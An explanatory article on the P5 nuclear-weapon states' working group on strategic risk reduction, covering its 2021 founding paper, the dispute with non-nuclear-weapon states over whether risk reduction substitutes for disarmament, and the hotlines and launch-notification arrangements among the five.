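# The P5 Process working group on strategic risk reduction and its agenda

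## How the five states set up the working group, 2009 to January 2022

The P5 Process is a series of consultations on nuclear policy that China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States have held since 2009. In December 2021 the five states announced that a working group of military and diplomatic experts would continue their talks about nuclear doctrines, meaning each state's declared policy on what its nuclear weapons are for and when it might use them. The group would also address strategic risk reduction, the five states' term for lowering the risk of nuclear use and of armed conflict involving states with nuclear weapons.

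The five states meet as parties to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and only these five qualify. All other parties have undertaken not to acquire nuclear weapons. In exchange, they have access to peaceful nuclear technology and the commitments in Article VI, which obliges every party "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race, on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty on general and complete disarmament, but sets no deadline. The parties review the treaty's implementation at a Review Conference, normally held every five years, where they seek consensus on a final document. They prepare for it in Preparatory Committee sessions in the years before.

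The name "P5" comes from the United Nations, where the same five states hold the permanent seats on the Security Council. Ford (2019), then a US assistant secretary of state, argued for "N5" instead in *The P5, the "N5," and the NPT Review Conference*, because "P5" might suggest that nuclear weapons earn a state its seat. "P5" is still the usual name.

### The P5 Process and its early products

The process was a British idea. The 2005 Review Conference had ended without a final document, and non-nuclear-weapon states were unhappy with the pace of disarmament. In February 2008 Des Browne, then UK defence secretary, offered to host a technical conference where the five states' nuclear laboratories would work on how to verify disarmament. According to *Overcoming disunity* (Hoell and Persbo, 2020), the agenda had widened by the time the first conference met in London on 3 and 4 September 2009,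 and most participants were policy officials. In their joint statement, reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), the five reaffirmed Article VI and noted that it binds all parties, not only them. The delegations also shared information about their doctrines and discussed how to respond to nuclear accidents.

The P5 Process has few fixed procedures. One state at a time chairs it, hosts the formal conference and coordinates the work. After 2010 each of the five volunteered for a turn: France in 2011, then the United States, Russia, China and the United Kingdom. Between conferences, officials at the level of undersecretary or deputy minister (the "principals") meet on the margins of other gatherings, as do ambassadors and experts. The five decide by consensus. Countryman (2025), in *The Potential of the P5 Process*, complains that long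 disagreements over timing, venue, agenda and rank have given them an excuse to avoid more intensive engagement. One official defended the loose structure, telling Hoell and Persbo that the process was "inherently informal" and warning against trying to define its structure. Sahil Shah, in the European Leadership Network's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), calls it a consultative forum that was not designed for negotiations.

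The P5 Process's early output was modest. In 2011 the five states set up a working group, later led by China, to write a glossary of nuclear terms so that negotiators from different countries would use the same words to mean the same things. *The Art of the Possible* (Berger and Chalmers, 2014) reports that about 200 of more than 2,000 submitted terms were shortlisted. The first edition came out for the 2015 Review Conference and disappointed some non-nuclear-weapon states because it borrowed several definitions from existing glossaries and lacked vocabulary for disarmament.

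France led work on a common reporting framework, a set of shared headings for national reports on how each state carries out the NPT. All five states filed reports under it in 2014. Berger and Chalmers judged the headings too general to build much confidence and found little new data on warheads or delivery vehicles. France, the United Kingdom and the United States had been willing to publish some totals for their forces, while China and Russia had not, and the framework did not change this. In 2014 Browne told an audience in Washington that he and his colleagues had inadvertently created "a cartel".

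### How risk reduction reached the agenda

Relations among the five worsened after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and no formal conference took place in 2017 or 2018, although officials kept meeting at lower levels. China restarted the series in Beijing on 30 January 2019. There the five agreed their first formal workplan, with five items:

- nuclear doctrines
- the second phase of the glossary
- a treaty to end production of fissile material for weapons
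- the protocol to Southeast Asia's nuclear-weapon-free zone treaty
- peaceful uses of nuclear energy

Risk reduction had no item of its own. But according to the Chinese ambassador Li Song's account to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, the five agreed to make "utmost efforts to prevent nuclear risks", particularly those arising from miscalculation and misperception.

That concern clearly belonged under the doctrine item, where work started slowly. The United Kingdom, which led the item, convened one expert meeting in New York in October 2019. A second, due in Geneva that November, was postponed to January 2020 because one state's experts were unavailable, and it had still not taken place by July 2020. Work continued by correspondence.

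Meanwhile, outside experts were pressing for something more regular. In late 2019, King's College London and the European Leadership Network (ELN), a network of former and serving European leaders that Browne chairs, ran two workshops with officials from the five states. King's College London's *Policy Recommendations* (2019), which came out of these workshops, proposed a working group on "strategic risk reduction and crisis stability" to run through the next review cycle. Its members would examine which deployments or behaviours could set off a crisis through misunderstanding, and how missile defences, cyber weapons and hypersonic glide vehicles affect strategic stability. They would also commission an inventory of every existing and past risk reduction measure.

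A follow-up, King's College London's *The P5 Process* (2020), identified that the five states mean different things by risk reduction, a difficulty that remains. China considers its pledge of no first use (never to be the first to use nuclear weapons in a conflict) a reasonable first step. France might answer that the doctrine talks already deal with the strategic side of risk reduction.

The European Leadership Network (ELN) continued its campaign. In *Why P5 strategic risk reduction is critical for reinvigorating the NPT*, Üzümcü (2020), a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, called for a permanent working group on strategic risk reduction. He argued that the five were clearly not ready to disarm and that doing nothing would further alienate other states. A broad agenda, in his view, would let them set aside matters of great military concern and start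 where they could agree. According to the ELN, 141 of its members signed a similar statement that year.

The United States was less enthusiastic. In his 2019 speech, Ford said he resisted holding meetings just to say they had happened. The US priority was a three-way arms control agreement with Russia and China, and he did not want meetings of the five to give those two countries an excuse to avoid it.

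Even so, at the London conference on 12 and 13 February 2020, the five agreed to continue their expert meetings on doctrine after the Review Conference. They also wanted their experts to "deepen their dialogue" on risk reduction before and after it. A government witness told the UK Parliament that this was one of the meeting's concrete decisions. The pandemic then delayed the Review Conference from April 2020 to January 2022. France took over the chair in September 2020 and held a virtual meeting of principals in July 2021. It reported afterwards that the five were ready to work on risk reduction "in the long-term".

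The communiqué of the Paris conference, held on 2 and 3 December 2021, lists doctrines and strategic risk reduction as separate lines of work for the first time. The five states wrote that they intended to build on their "fruitful work" on risk reduction during the next review cycle. Neither this communiqué nor the British statement on the London conference mentions a working group on the subject, but a reference to one followed four days later.

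### The working paper of December 2021

The founding text is the P5's *Strategic risk reduction*, a four-page working paper dated 7 December 2021 (UN document NPT/CONF.2020/WP.33). The five states addressed it to the Review Conference then due in January 2022. A working paper sets out a position but is not binding, even on the states that sign it.

The five states define risk reduction broadly, as lowering the chance of "nuclear use and armed conflict" wherever a nuclear-armed state is involved. This includes conventional wars, which might turn nuclear, and conflicts involving India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan, which do not belong to the P5 Process. The five focus on mistakes, in which a government misreads a rival's policies or intentions or fails to foresee the consequences of its own actions. They address deliberate nuclear use only indirectly, through the aim of preventing wars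 that might lead to it. The paper does not cover the size of arsenals, how quickly forces can launch, or no first use.

The five states derive three elements from this definition. The first is bilateral and multilateral dialogue on how each side perceives threats. They hope this dialogue will produce confidence-building measures and, "where applicable and appropriate", openings for eventual arms control agreements.

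Under the heading of clarity, the five states make the unusually frank admission that "ambiguity is inherent in some strategies of nuclear deterrence", often because a state wants its adversary to be uncertain. They argue that transparency and dialogue are still needed to prevent miscalculation. They do not say how to decide how much ambiguity is too much, which is arguably the hardest question in a discussion of doctrine. They prefer bilateral channels for specific flashpoints.

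The remaining element is crisis tools. These are communication links and protocols that give leaders more time to decide and let one government find out what another intends, and procedures for settling a crisis by diplomacy. The five add that the safety and security of nuclear weapons reinforce all three elements and are essential to "a credible and effective deterrent". They evidently see no conflict between reducing risk and maintaining deterrence, though many non-nuclear-weapon states do.

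Next comes a list of eight measures already in existence. The table sets each beside the words the five use about its future.

| Existing measure | Who takes part | What the five write about its future |
|---|---|---|
| Formal agreements such as hotlines, military channels and missile launch notification | Pairs of states | They intend to continue and to "pursue new opportunities" |
| Regular talks on strategic stability | Pairs of states | They continue to recognise the value |
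| The P5 Process | All five | It is a framework for continued engagement |
| The glossary | All five | Nothing specific |
| Discussion of doctrines and policies | All five | Nothing here; the closing section provides for it |
| Political statements of restraint and reassurance | One state, two, or a group | They seek to increase trust |
| De-targeting, meaning that they do not aim nuclear weapons at any state | Each state | They will continue to support it |
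| Crisis communication channels | Pairs of states | They continue to recognise these as a key element |

Hotlines effectively appear twice, in the first and last rows. Three of the eight entries are the P5 Process itself and two of its activities. The lines and notices that officers would use in an emergency are all bilateral, and the five states do not commit to extending any of them to pairs of states that lack them. De-targeting is a declaration with no provision for verification.

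Most of the paper's commitments are in its last section. There the five states "recommit to taking appropriate measures" but name none. They also state that they had committed at London and Paris to continue their exchanges after the Review Conference. A working group of military and diplomatic experts is to discuss doctrines and risk reduction "as separate but related topics". On risk reduction, the experts will share ideas and best practices and "explore opportunities for practical measures". The paper thus commits the five politically to keep talking in a particular format. It sets no timetable or expected product and commits no state to a new risk reduction measure.

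The sentence may not have created a new group. Hoell (2022), in *Working paper on strategic risk reduction*, reads it as adding risk reduction to an existing doctrines group, and Hoell and Persbo had listed the doctrine meetings among the process's working groups in 2020. On that reading, the five states widened the group's remit and extended its life. The phrase "separate but related" probably accommodates the disagreement that King's College London had described. In the Paris communiqué, the five had called the doctrine talks "a tangible risk reduction measure", so a government satisfied with the talks alone could join the group without accepting that further steps had to follow.

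The five states appear never to have published terms of reference for the group, a list of its members or a record of its meetings. The James Martin Center's collection, which runs from the first London conference to the British chair of 2025 and 2026, contains communiqués, briefings and short press notices, but none of these documents. The five were similarly guarded at the 2020 London conference, where outside experts pressed them for examples of misunderstandings that the doctrine talks had cleared up. They declined to give any, probably to avoid embarrassing one another. Without published records, outsiders have to judge the group by what officials choose to tell them. The European Leadership Network welcomed the announcement of the group but promptly asked for the substantive programme of work it lacked, one that would lead to concrete measures within the next review cycle.

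### The joint statement of January 2022

On 3 January 2022 the leaders of the five states issued a joint statement on preventing nuclear war and avoiding arms races. Its best-known sentence affirms that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought".

The words come from the security section of Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's joint statement at their Geneva summit of 19 to 21 November 1985 (The American Presidency Project, *Joint Soviet-United States Statement on the Summit Meeting in Geneva*, 1985; Reagan Library, 1985). Countryman mistakenly attributes the words to their 1986 Reykjavik summit.

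It took some years to get all five states to repeat the sentence. China had long asked for a joint reaffirmation, and Russia said it had proposed one to Donald Trump in 2018. Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin affirmed the sentence together in 2021, and Putin and Xi Jinping did so soon afterwards, which left Britain and France. According to the ELN, some diplomats explained the hesitation by saying the point was self-evident, while others thought the sentence would constrain nuclear policy unnecessarily. The ELN lobbied hard, including with a private letter to Emmanuel Macron in December 2021, and credits itself with some of the result. As far as the public record shows, no government has confirmed that. The leaders had timed their statement for the Review Conference and released it even though the pandemic had postponed the conference again.

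The leaders' joint statement of January 2022 added several other commitments to its affirmation that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Countryman, a former US assistant secretary of state, writes that during the negotiation each of the five insisted on adding text that diluted the "powerful simplicity" of the original. He does not identify who added what, and he had left government years earlier, so his account is informed but not first-hand. The text is consistent with it. Directly after that sentence, the leaders defend deterrence by affirming that nuclear weapons, for as long as they exist, "should serve defensive purposes, deter aggression, and prevent war". They later restate their Article VI obligation, repeat the pledge on de-targeting, and express a desire for a security environment "more conducive to progress on disarmament".

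How much the statement's central sentence rules out is debatable. Ford (2025), in *Nuclear Doctrines and Prospects for P5 Dialogue*, warns against taking it literally, since deterrence works only if an adversary sees some chance that the weapons will be used. He argues that the United States should explain that the sentence expresses a hope and does not weaken its resolve to deter. On his reading, the statement is compatible with every doctrine the five states already had.

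In October 2021 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit organisation, had proposed a more demanding declaration, in which the five would affirm the same sentence, commit to letting it guide their "rhetoric, doctrines, policies, postures, and actions", and announce a working group on risk reduction (NTI, 2021). The leaders adopted the sentence but left out the commitment and did not mention the working group, so the group's public mandate remained a few lines at the end of the December paper.

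## Whether risk reduction stands in for disarmament: the dispute since 2022

The Review Conference for which the five states had written their working paper finally met in New York from 1 to 26 August 2022. Russia had invaded Ukraine that February, and its troops were occupying the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant. The parties still came close to agreeing on a final document. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Clock Ticks Down*, counted 187 paragraphs on the treaty's record and 102 on future action in the draft. On the last day, Russia objected to passages on Zaporizhzhia, including one on the importance of Ukrainian control over the plant. Because the parties decide by consensus, Russia's objection blocked the document. They adopted only a procedural report, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reprints.

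*Nuclear Risk Reduction*, a compendium of official proposals for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), reports that risk reduction did not cause the draft to fail (Opatowski, 2026). The draft called on the five to intensify their dialogue, among themselves and with non-nuclear-weapon states, about the causes of international tension, how to build trust and the effects of new technologies. It also supported better lines of communication, exchanges of data and advance notice of military activities. Most of this resembled what the five had written in December 2021, which may explain why it stayed in the text. It was much harder to settle whether such measures count as disarmament.

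### What the non-nuclear-weapon states asked for

The Stockholm Initiative, a group of non-nuclear-weapon states that Sweden convened in 2019, was the most willing to work with the five. The Initiative's *A nuclear risk reduction package* (2022), which names 31 supporting states, calls risk reduction a part of disarmament and a "necessary interim measure" until nuclear weapons are gone. It encourages the five to pursue the subject "for instance in a working group", which they had by then announced, but proposes a fuller agenda than theirs. Its topics for discussion include hotlines, joint data centres, lower readiness for nuclear forces, limits on certain types of weapon, and legally binding negative security assurances, which are promises not to use nuclear weapons against states that have none.

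The Stockholm Initiative also wanted to end the five states' sole control of the subject. It proposed making risk reduction a standing item in the NPT review cycle. Co-facilitators from both nuclear-weapon and non-nuclear-weapon states would run discussions between sessions and report to the next Review Conference. This was arguably the most demanding part of the package, since the five publish almost nothing about their own group.

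*Measures to reduce the breadth of risks associated with nuclear weapons* (2022), by Austria and 16 other states, begins its main list of 17 measures with four reductions in warheads: deployed strategic weapons, then non-strategic and non-deployed ones, then surplus stocks, then the global total. Further down, the sponsors ask for an end to launch-on-warning, the practice of firing missiles on a warning of attack before any warhead has landed. Elsewhere they propose no first use as an interim step. They also classify any posture that asserts a right to use nuclear weapons first as increasing the risk of nuclear conflict. Every P5 state except China asserts that right in its declared policy.

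Hotlines and launch notices, the core of the five states' list, do not appear in the Austrian paper. Its sponsors took much of their list from the report of a 2016 UN working group that the nuclear-armed states had boycotted, so the difference is not surprising. Both lists include the safety and security of stockpiles and the Reagan-Gorbachev sentence about nuclear war.

The New Agenda Coalition (Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa) devoted its 2022 paper to disarmament and addressed risk directly in a 2024 paper. Opatowski records that the coalition wanted the states with the largest arsenals to lead on reductions, supported continued dialogue among the P5, and asked them to keep nuclear talks separate from their other disputes. It also regards strengthening the NPT as a form of risk reduction.

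The five states write of "strategic" risk, Austria and its co-sponsors of "nuclear" risk, and the Stockholm Initiative of both. The choice of term affects which dangers and remedies are covered. The five states' definition centres on governments misreading each other, for which the natural remedy is communication. But a warhead can detonate by accident, or an intruder can corrupt a warning system, even when governments understand each other. "Nuclear" risk covers those cases more clearly, and the remedies then include lower alert levels and fewer weapons. In arms control, "strategic" also usually describes long-range forces, so the word could seem to leave out the short-range weapons that the Austrian paper singles out as lowering the threshold for use.

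Not everyone distinguishes between the terms. Opatowski, for example, treats them as synonyms. But a government that accepts only the "strategic" wording can report a new hotline as progress and call warhead numbers a separate subject.

### The substitution argument

Opatowski cites concerns from Egypt, Iran and South Africa that risk reduction will distract from disarmament or replace it. The argument for their concern starts from Ford's point that deterrence works only if an adversary sees some chance of nuclear use. A state that relies on deterrence must therefore preserve some of that risk, which better communication cannot remove even if it makes mistakes less likely.

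The states that have joined or signed the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) made this point at the 2026 Review Conference. The treaty has been in force since 2021, and none of the five has joined it. These states said that deterrence entails "significant, even potentially existential risks to humanity". Indonesia added that deterrence "sustains the conditions for its escalation", according to *NPT News in Review* (2026), a bulletin by the disarmament campaigners Reaching Critical Will.

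The problem grows with time because even a small annual risk accumulates. If the chance of nuclear war were a constant 1 per cent a year, a figure used here only for illustration, the cumulative chance over 50 years would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent. Halving the annual chance would lower this to about 22 per cent, but the cumulative chance would still reach 39 per cent after a century. On these assumptions, risk reduction postpones the danger, which would end only if nuclear weapons were eliminated.

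If governments and voters come to believe that hotlines and doctrine talks have made deterrence safe, they will feel less urgency about giving it up. The five encourage that belief by treating risk reduction as compatible with deterrence. They can also present each measure as a contribution to Article VI while keeping every warhead. To non-nuclear-weapon states this looks like a breach of the bargain, because making arsenals safer does not meet the five's commitment to disarm. The *Draft Report of MC I*, produced by the NPT Review Conference's disarmament committee in August 2022, recalled that these states had renounced nuclear weapons in the context of "corresponding legally binding commitments" by the five to disarm.

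There is good evidence that the five count risk reduction towards disarmament. *Getting P5 strategic risk reduction right* (Meier and Hoell, 2020) says that they regard new risk reduction measures as genuine progress towards their Article VI obligations, while many non-aligned states regard them as a modest contribution. The evidence that risk reduction has displaced disarmament is weaker. Nothing in the public record suggests that any of the five would have given up warheads if it had not been able to offer talks instead, and China's nuclear expansion and the collapse of US-Russian arms control have other causes.

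Most critics do not want the five to stop their work on risk reduction. Austria and 16 other states ask for a long list of interim measures, adding only that their support for these "does not imply support for any possession or use of nuclear weapons". They mostly object to a definition of risk reduction that leaves out the weapons.

### How the replies fare against the record

Supporters of risk reduction reply that governments can agree on it when they cannot agree on cuts. Cold War history supports them. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 and signed an agreement on preventing accidental war in 1971, before any treaty capped their strategic forces. More recently, in November 2024, the presidents of China and the United States agreed that humans, and not artificial intelligence, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, even though China's stockpile had just grown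 by about 100 warheads in a year, by the US Defense Department's estimate. The TPNW Scientific Advisory Group's *Update to the 2023 report of the Scientific Advisory Group* (2025), written by experts who advise the ban treaty's members, welcomes the agreement as a step that could prevent some new risks. But all of these agreements are between two states, so they are limited evidence of what five can agree on.

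The second reply is that such measures lower the danger now, and the arithmetic above supports this reply as much as it supports the critics. On those invented figures, halving the annual risk would cut the chance of nuclear war over 50 years by 17 percentage points, a large benefit even if the measures were not a permanent solution.

Nobody can show how much any measure lowers the risk of nuclear use. The TPNW Scientific Advisory Group considers the available data insufficient for meaningful estimates of that risk in an actual conflict. It also cites accounts that US intelligence put the chance of Russian nuclear use in Ukraine at 50 per cent or higher in late 2022. The five leaders had issued their joint statement less than a year earlier, and the hotline was in place. In November 2024 Russia lowered its declared threshold for nuclear use. The 2022 crisis might have been worse without channels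 between Washington and Moscow, but it shows that declarations and hotlines do not restrain a government that finds nuclear threats useful.

The mechanism is at least plausible for some measures. Historical evidence indicates that nuclear exercises held during a crisis can look like preparations for an attack. The TPNW Scientific Advisory Group therefore suggests that the ban treaty's members, the states most opposed to deterrence, consider proposals for advance notice of such exercises, limits on them, and a moratorium in times and regions of crisis. The group thus sees value in measures that leave the weapons in place.

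The claim that risk reduction builds trust for later cuts has the least support. Its best example is the pair of nuclear risk reduction centres in Moscow and Washington. The two governments agreed to create them in September 1987, three months before signing the treaty that eliminated their intermediate-range missiles. But they had been negotiating over those missiles since 1981, and a general improvement in relations probably contributed more to both agreements than the first did to the second.

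The centres' later work, however, suggests that risk reduction depends partly on arms control. Opatowski reports that the Washington centre processed about 24,000 notifications under New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic nuclear forces, so much of the channel's traffic existed because a treaty required it. Several states have argued that risk reduction would be much less useful without arms control. New START expired on 5 February 2026, so their argument may now be tested.

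No cuts have followed the five states' paper of December 2021. The TPNW Scientific Advisory Group put the world total at about 12,300 warheads at the start of 2025, up from 12,120 a year earlier. The rise is small and rests on outside estimates, and the total includes roughly 2,700 Russian and US weapons awaiting dismantlement, but the theory would lead one to expect a fall. Reaching Critical Will noted critically that, at the 2026 Review Conference, France announced an "upward adjustment" of its arsenal while maintaining that it fully complied with its disarmament obligations. A few years that include a major European war are not a fair test of trust-building, but its advocates have rarely specified how long it should take or what would count as failure.

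As a partial remedy, Meier and Hoell suggested in 2020 that the five report on risk reduction in a standard format and hold regular, structured meetings with groups such as the Stockholm Initiative. Other states could then judge whether the measures were leading to further progress. Meier and Hoell expected support from many of NATO's non-nuclear members, who stand between the two sides. Germany wanted the five to do more, while Poland and others in central and eastern Europe feared measures that might weaken deterrence.

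### The search for common wording, 2025 and 2026

By 2025 some states on both sides had agreed on how to describe the relationship between risk reduction and disarmament. *Reducing the risk of nuclear conflict* (2025), a working paper by Argentina and 16 other states for that year's Preparatory Committee, describes risk reduction as "neither a substitute nor a prerequisite for nuclear disarmament". Saying it is not a substitute reassures states that expect the five to stop at hotlines, while saying it is not a prerequisite rules out the argument that disarmament must wait until the world is safer.

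Argentina and 16 other states signed the text, including France, the United Kingdom, the United States and four members of the TPNW (Ireland, Kazakhstan, the Philippines and Thailand). Agreement among these states was an achievement, but they reached it partly by leaving out the most contentious requests. They ask for crisis-proof communication lines, negative security assurances, less inflammatory rhetoric and more time for leaders to decide. They recall the five states' undertaking to eliminate their arsenals and mention new arms control agreements, but they do not propose a warhead freeze or a no-first-use pledge.

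China and Russia, unlike the other three P5 states, did not sign the paper. It gives no reason, though its complaint about a lack of dialogue and transparency "in particular by some States" probably made them less willing to sign. China has also argued in its working papers that preventing crises matters more than managing them. Their absence weakens the claim that risk reduction is the easy part, because the list they did not endorse asked for no cuts.

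The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, a group of 12 states that includes US allies such as Germany and Japan and TPNW members such as Mexico and Nigeria, went further in March 2026. In its *Recommendations for consideration by the 2026 Review Conference* (2026), the group asks the five to agree and carry out tangible risk reduction measures, to affirm that these are "in no way a substitute for nuclear disarmament", and to report to the Preparatory Committee in 2028 on both risk reduction and cuts. Disputes then stymied the conference, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026).

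The table compares these papers with the five states' own.

| Paper | Warheads | Readiness and targeting | First use and doctrine | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five states, 2021 | Nothing on the size of arsenals | De-targeting | Talks on doctrine | Hotlines, military channels, launch notices |
| Stockholm Initiative, 2022 | Early fulfilment of existing disarmament commitments | Lower operational status | A smaller role for nuclear weapons | Hotlines, joint data centres |
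| Austria and 16 other states, 2022 | A freeze, and cuts in all types | An end to launch-on-warning | No first use | Nothing on hotlines |
| Argentina and 16 other states, 2025 | Existing and new arms control agreements | De-targeting, more time for decisions | Dialogue on restraint | Crisis-proof lines, notification, data exchange |
| Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, 2026 | Cuts in all types, leading to elimination | De-alerting | Restraint in declarations, published doctrines | Crisis-proof lines, risk reduction centres |

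The UNIDIR compendium, released in April 2026, finds a similar pattern across more than 100 official documents from 2015 to 2024. Opatowski recorded which measures states explicitly linked to risk reduction. The nuclear-weapon states gave more attention to arms control agreements, and non-nuclear-weapon states to reductions in stockpiles and deployments. Mentions of hotlines, data exchanges and risk reduction centres came mainly from the five and some non-nuclear-weapon states. Both groups often raised transparency but differed on what it should cover.

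The contrast is clearest on operational measures. The five most often mention de-targeting, which a crew can reverse quickly. Non-nuclear-weapon states more often raise de-alerting, which lengthens the time needed to launch, for instance by storing warheads apart from missiles, and so reduces the owner's readiness somewhat. The five thus prefer the measure that restricts their forces less.

Opatowski's figures are counts of mentions, but two states that mention the same measure may want different versions of it. Her framework also counts warhead reductions as risk reduction, the broad reading that Austria favours and the five avoided in their own paper. China also complicates the division, because it has joined non-nuclear-weapon states in proposing that the largest arsenals be cut first.

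The TPNW states restated their position at their treaty's first review conference, held in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. They adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). In the passages quoted in Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026), they say that deterrence doctrines "create unacceptable nuclear risks" and promise to confront nuclear dangers through "concrete action and dialogue", including with states outside the treaty. That leaves room to discuss interim measures with the five but does not endorse the five states' agenda.

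António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the same conference that the total elimination of nuclear weapons is "the only guarantee they will never be used again" (allAfrica, *Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer*, 2026). France, the United Kingdom and the United States had signed nearly identical wording in 2025. The disagreement is over what their governments must do until the weapons are eliminated.

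The Arms Control Association's *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), a statement to the conference by a US advocacy group, also argued that the ban treaty (TPNW) had not put enough pressure on the nuclear-weapon states and was not an adequate response to nuclear risks by itself. It urged the treaty's members to press for a freeze on nuclear forces, negotiated cuts, and technical talks among the five on the risks of AI in nuclear and dual-use military systems.

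## Hotlines, launch notices and doctrine talks, 2022 to 2025

While NPT members argued over whether risk reduction counts as disarmament, experts from the five states kept meeting to discuss it. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 changed who attended. The principals had last met in December 2021. Over the next three years, Countryman writes, the five states sent officials two levels below them, who met less often and discussed only nuclear posture and risk reduction. These talks were the only meaningful contact between Russian nuclear officials and their Western counterparts. Some participants considered them more substantive than the talks among their superiors.

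The table lists nine meetings from August 2022 to the end of 2024.

| Date and place | Chair | What became public |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022, New York | United States | A side event at the Review Conference |
| October 2022, New York | United States | A short meeting |
| 2 and 3 February 2023, Dubai | United States | The topic, and an agreement to meet again |
| 13 and 14 June 2023, Cairo | United States | A US statement naming risk reduction and doctrines as topics |
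| August 2023, Vienna | United States | Place and month |
| October 2023, New York | Russia | A working-level meeting beside a UN committee session |
| 29 February 2024, Riyadh | Russia | A Russian notice with no account of the discussion |
| 23 July 2024, Geneva | Russia | A Russian notice that this was the last event of its turn |
| 4 December 2024, Dubai | China | A Chinese notice of a "candid discussion" on doctrines |

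The five states did not publicly announce any new measure from these meetings, though they sent serious delegations. Rosa Hernández reports in *NPT Nuclear-Weapon States Meet in Dubai* (2023) that each state sent officials from its foreign and defence ministries and its armed forces. After Cairo, the US State Department praised the delegations' professional approach, according to Interfax's *U.S., China, France, Russia, UK discuss strategic risks at expert level*. But the number of meetings fell from five during the US turn to three during the Russian one.

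Emmanuelle Maitre, a French contributor to Dall'Arche, Doyle and colleagues' *European and P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), defends the secrecy, arguing that the five can talk openly about sensitive matters only if most of their work stays confidential. Her argument may justify withholding what delegates said, but it hardly explains why the notices are so vague about the agenda. The most specific list of topics comes from the US turn as chair, when, according to the Arms Control Association, Washington wanted to discuss transparency, notices of missile launches, human control over nuclear use, emergency communication among all five, and nuclear postures.

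### How crisis lines work, and who has them

A hotline is a dedicated link that two governments keep ready so their leaders can communicate in an emergency. The link that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 carries text. Each side writes in its own language, operators encrypt and send the message, and the other side translates it for its leader. This is slower than a telephone call, but it leaves an exact record and gives both leaders time to consult advisers. Operators regularly exchange test messages. Military hotlines connect defence ministries or commanders, who can use them to resolve an incident, such as a near-collision between aircraft, before it reaches a president.

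A nuclear risk reduction centre handles more routine traffic than a hotline. Duty officers send and receive notices in fixed formats, translate them and pass them to the agencies that need them. The US centre is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the defence ministry. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies records that when delegates from the other four states toured the US centre in 2012, its staff were handling notices under New START, a missile code and a European agreement on conventional forces. Shah, the British contributor to the 2026 collection, calls the two centres the "gold standard" because their staff work around the clock and have never lost contact. Handling notices every day also keeps the staff in practice, which a line used only in emergencies cannot do.

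However, a hotline does not guarantee that the other side will answer. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his US counterpart after US forces shot down a Chinese balloon.

The five capitals form ten pairs, and some pairs have more hotlines than others. The table gives the year governments agreed on or opened each line. It is probably incomplete, because governments do not announce every line.

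| Pair | Leaders' line | Military line | Launch notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia and United States | 1963 | Lines to avoid clashes over Syria (2015) and around Ukraine (2022) | 1988 agreement; Hague Code |
| China and United States | 1998 | 2008 | No agreement |
| China and Russia | 1998 | 2008 | 2009 agreement |
| France and Russia | 1966 | Unclear | Hague Code |
| Russia and United Kingdom | 1967 | Unclear | Hague Code |
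| China and France | None publicly known | None publicly known | No agreement |
| China and United Kingdom | None publicly known | None publicly known | No agreement |
| France and United Kingdom; France and United States; United Kingdom and United States | Secure links between allies | Secure links between allies | Hague Code |

The gaps matter most in a crisis that involves more than two of the five. Suppose an early-warning satellite fails without explanation and each government wants to tell the other four that it was not responsible. They would need to send 20 messages (5 × 4) over separate lines, and some pairs of capitals may have no line. A shared channel would reduce that to five messages and give every government the same text.

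A shared channel also has drawbacks. Two governments close to war may not want the other three reading their exchange, so the system would need private links as well as a common one. All five would also have to trust the equipment, which is difficult for states that spy on one another.

Proposals for such a channel have become more modest. In 2022 the European Leadership Network wanted the working group to decide on measures such as hotlines and risk reduction centres. The United States raised five-way emergency networks during its turn as chair. By April 2026 Shah was suggesting that the five start by mapping their existing channels, sharing advice on maintenance, simplifying the rules for use and adding backups that would survive technical disruption. They could then work towards secure links between all the authorities that control nuclear weapons, and explore a multilateral platform.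 His first steps are more realistic because they require no new agreement on hardware, but they would not fill the empty cells in the table.

### From launch notice to detection

A missile test looks much like the start of an attack during its first minutes, so advance notice helps the other side distinguish the two. At least 24 hours before the United States test-fires a land-based intercontinental missile from California towards the Marshall Islands, the US centre sends its Russian counterpart the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warhead should land. Russian duty officers forward this to the people who run the early-warning system. After lift-off, satellites can detect the heat of the exhaust, and radars can track the missile once it rises above their horizon. If the launch point and predicted path match the notice, officers have good reason to treat the launch as a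 test.

A launch notice may be most likely to go astray inside the receiving government. In January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a Norwegian research rocket that resembled a submarine-launched missile, and the alert reached President Boris Yeltsin. Norway had given notice of the launch, but the notice had not reached the operators. How close Russia came to responding remains disputed.

Three arrangements cover notice of missile launches by P5 states. The 1988 US-Soviet agreement applies to strategic missiles launched from land or submarines in any direction, and the two sides exchange notices through their risk reduction centres. China and Russia signed an agreement in 2009 and extended it for ten years in 2020. It covers ballistic missiles and space rockets, but is reportedly limited to longer-range launches towards the other country. The 2002 Hague Code of Conduct is open to all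 states and has more than 140 subscribers, including every P5 state except China. Subscribers make a political commitment, which is not legally binding, to announce launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets.

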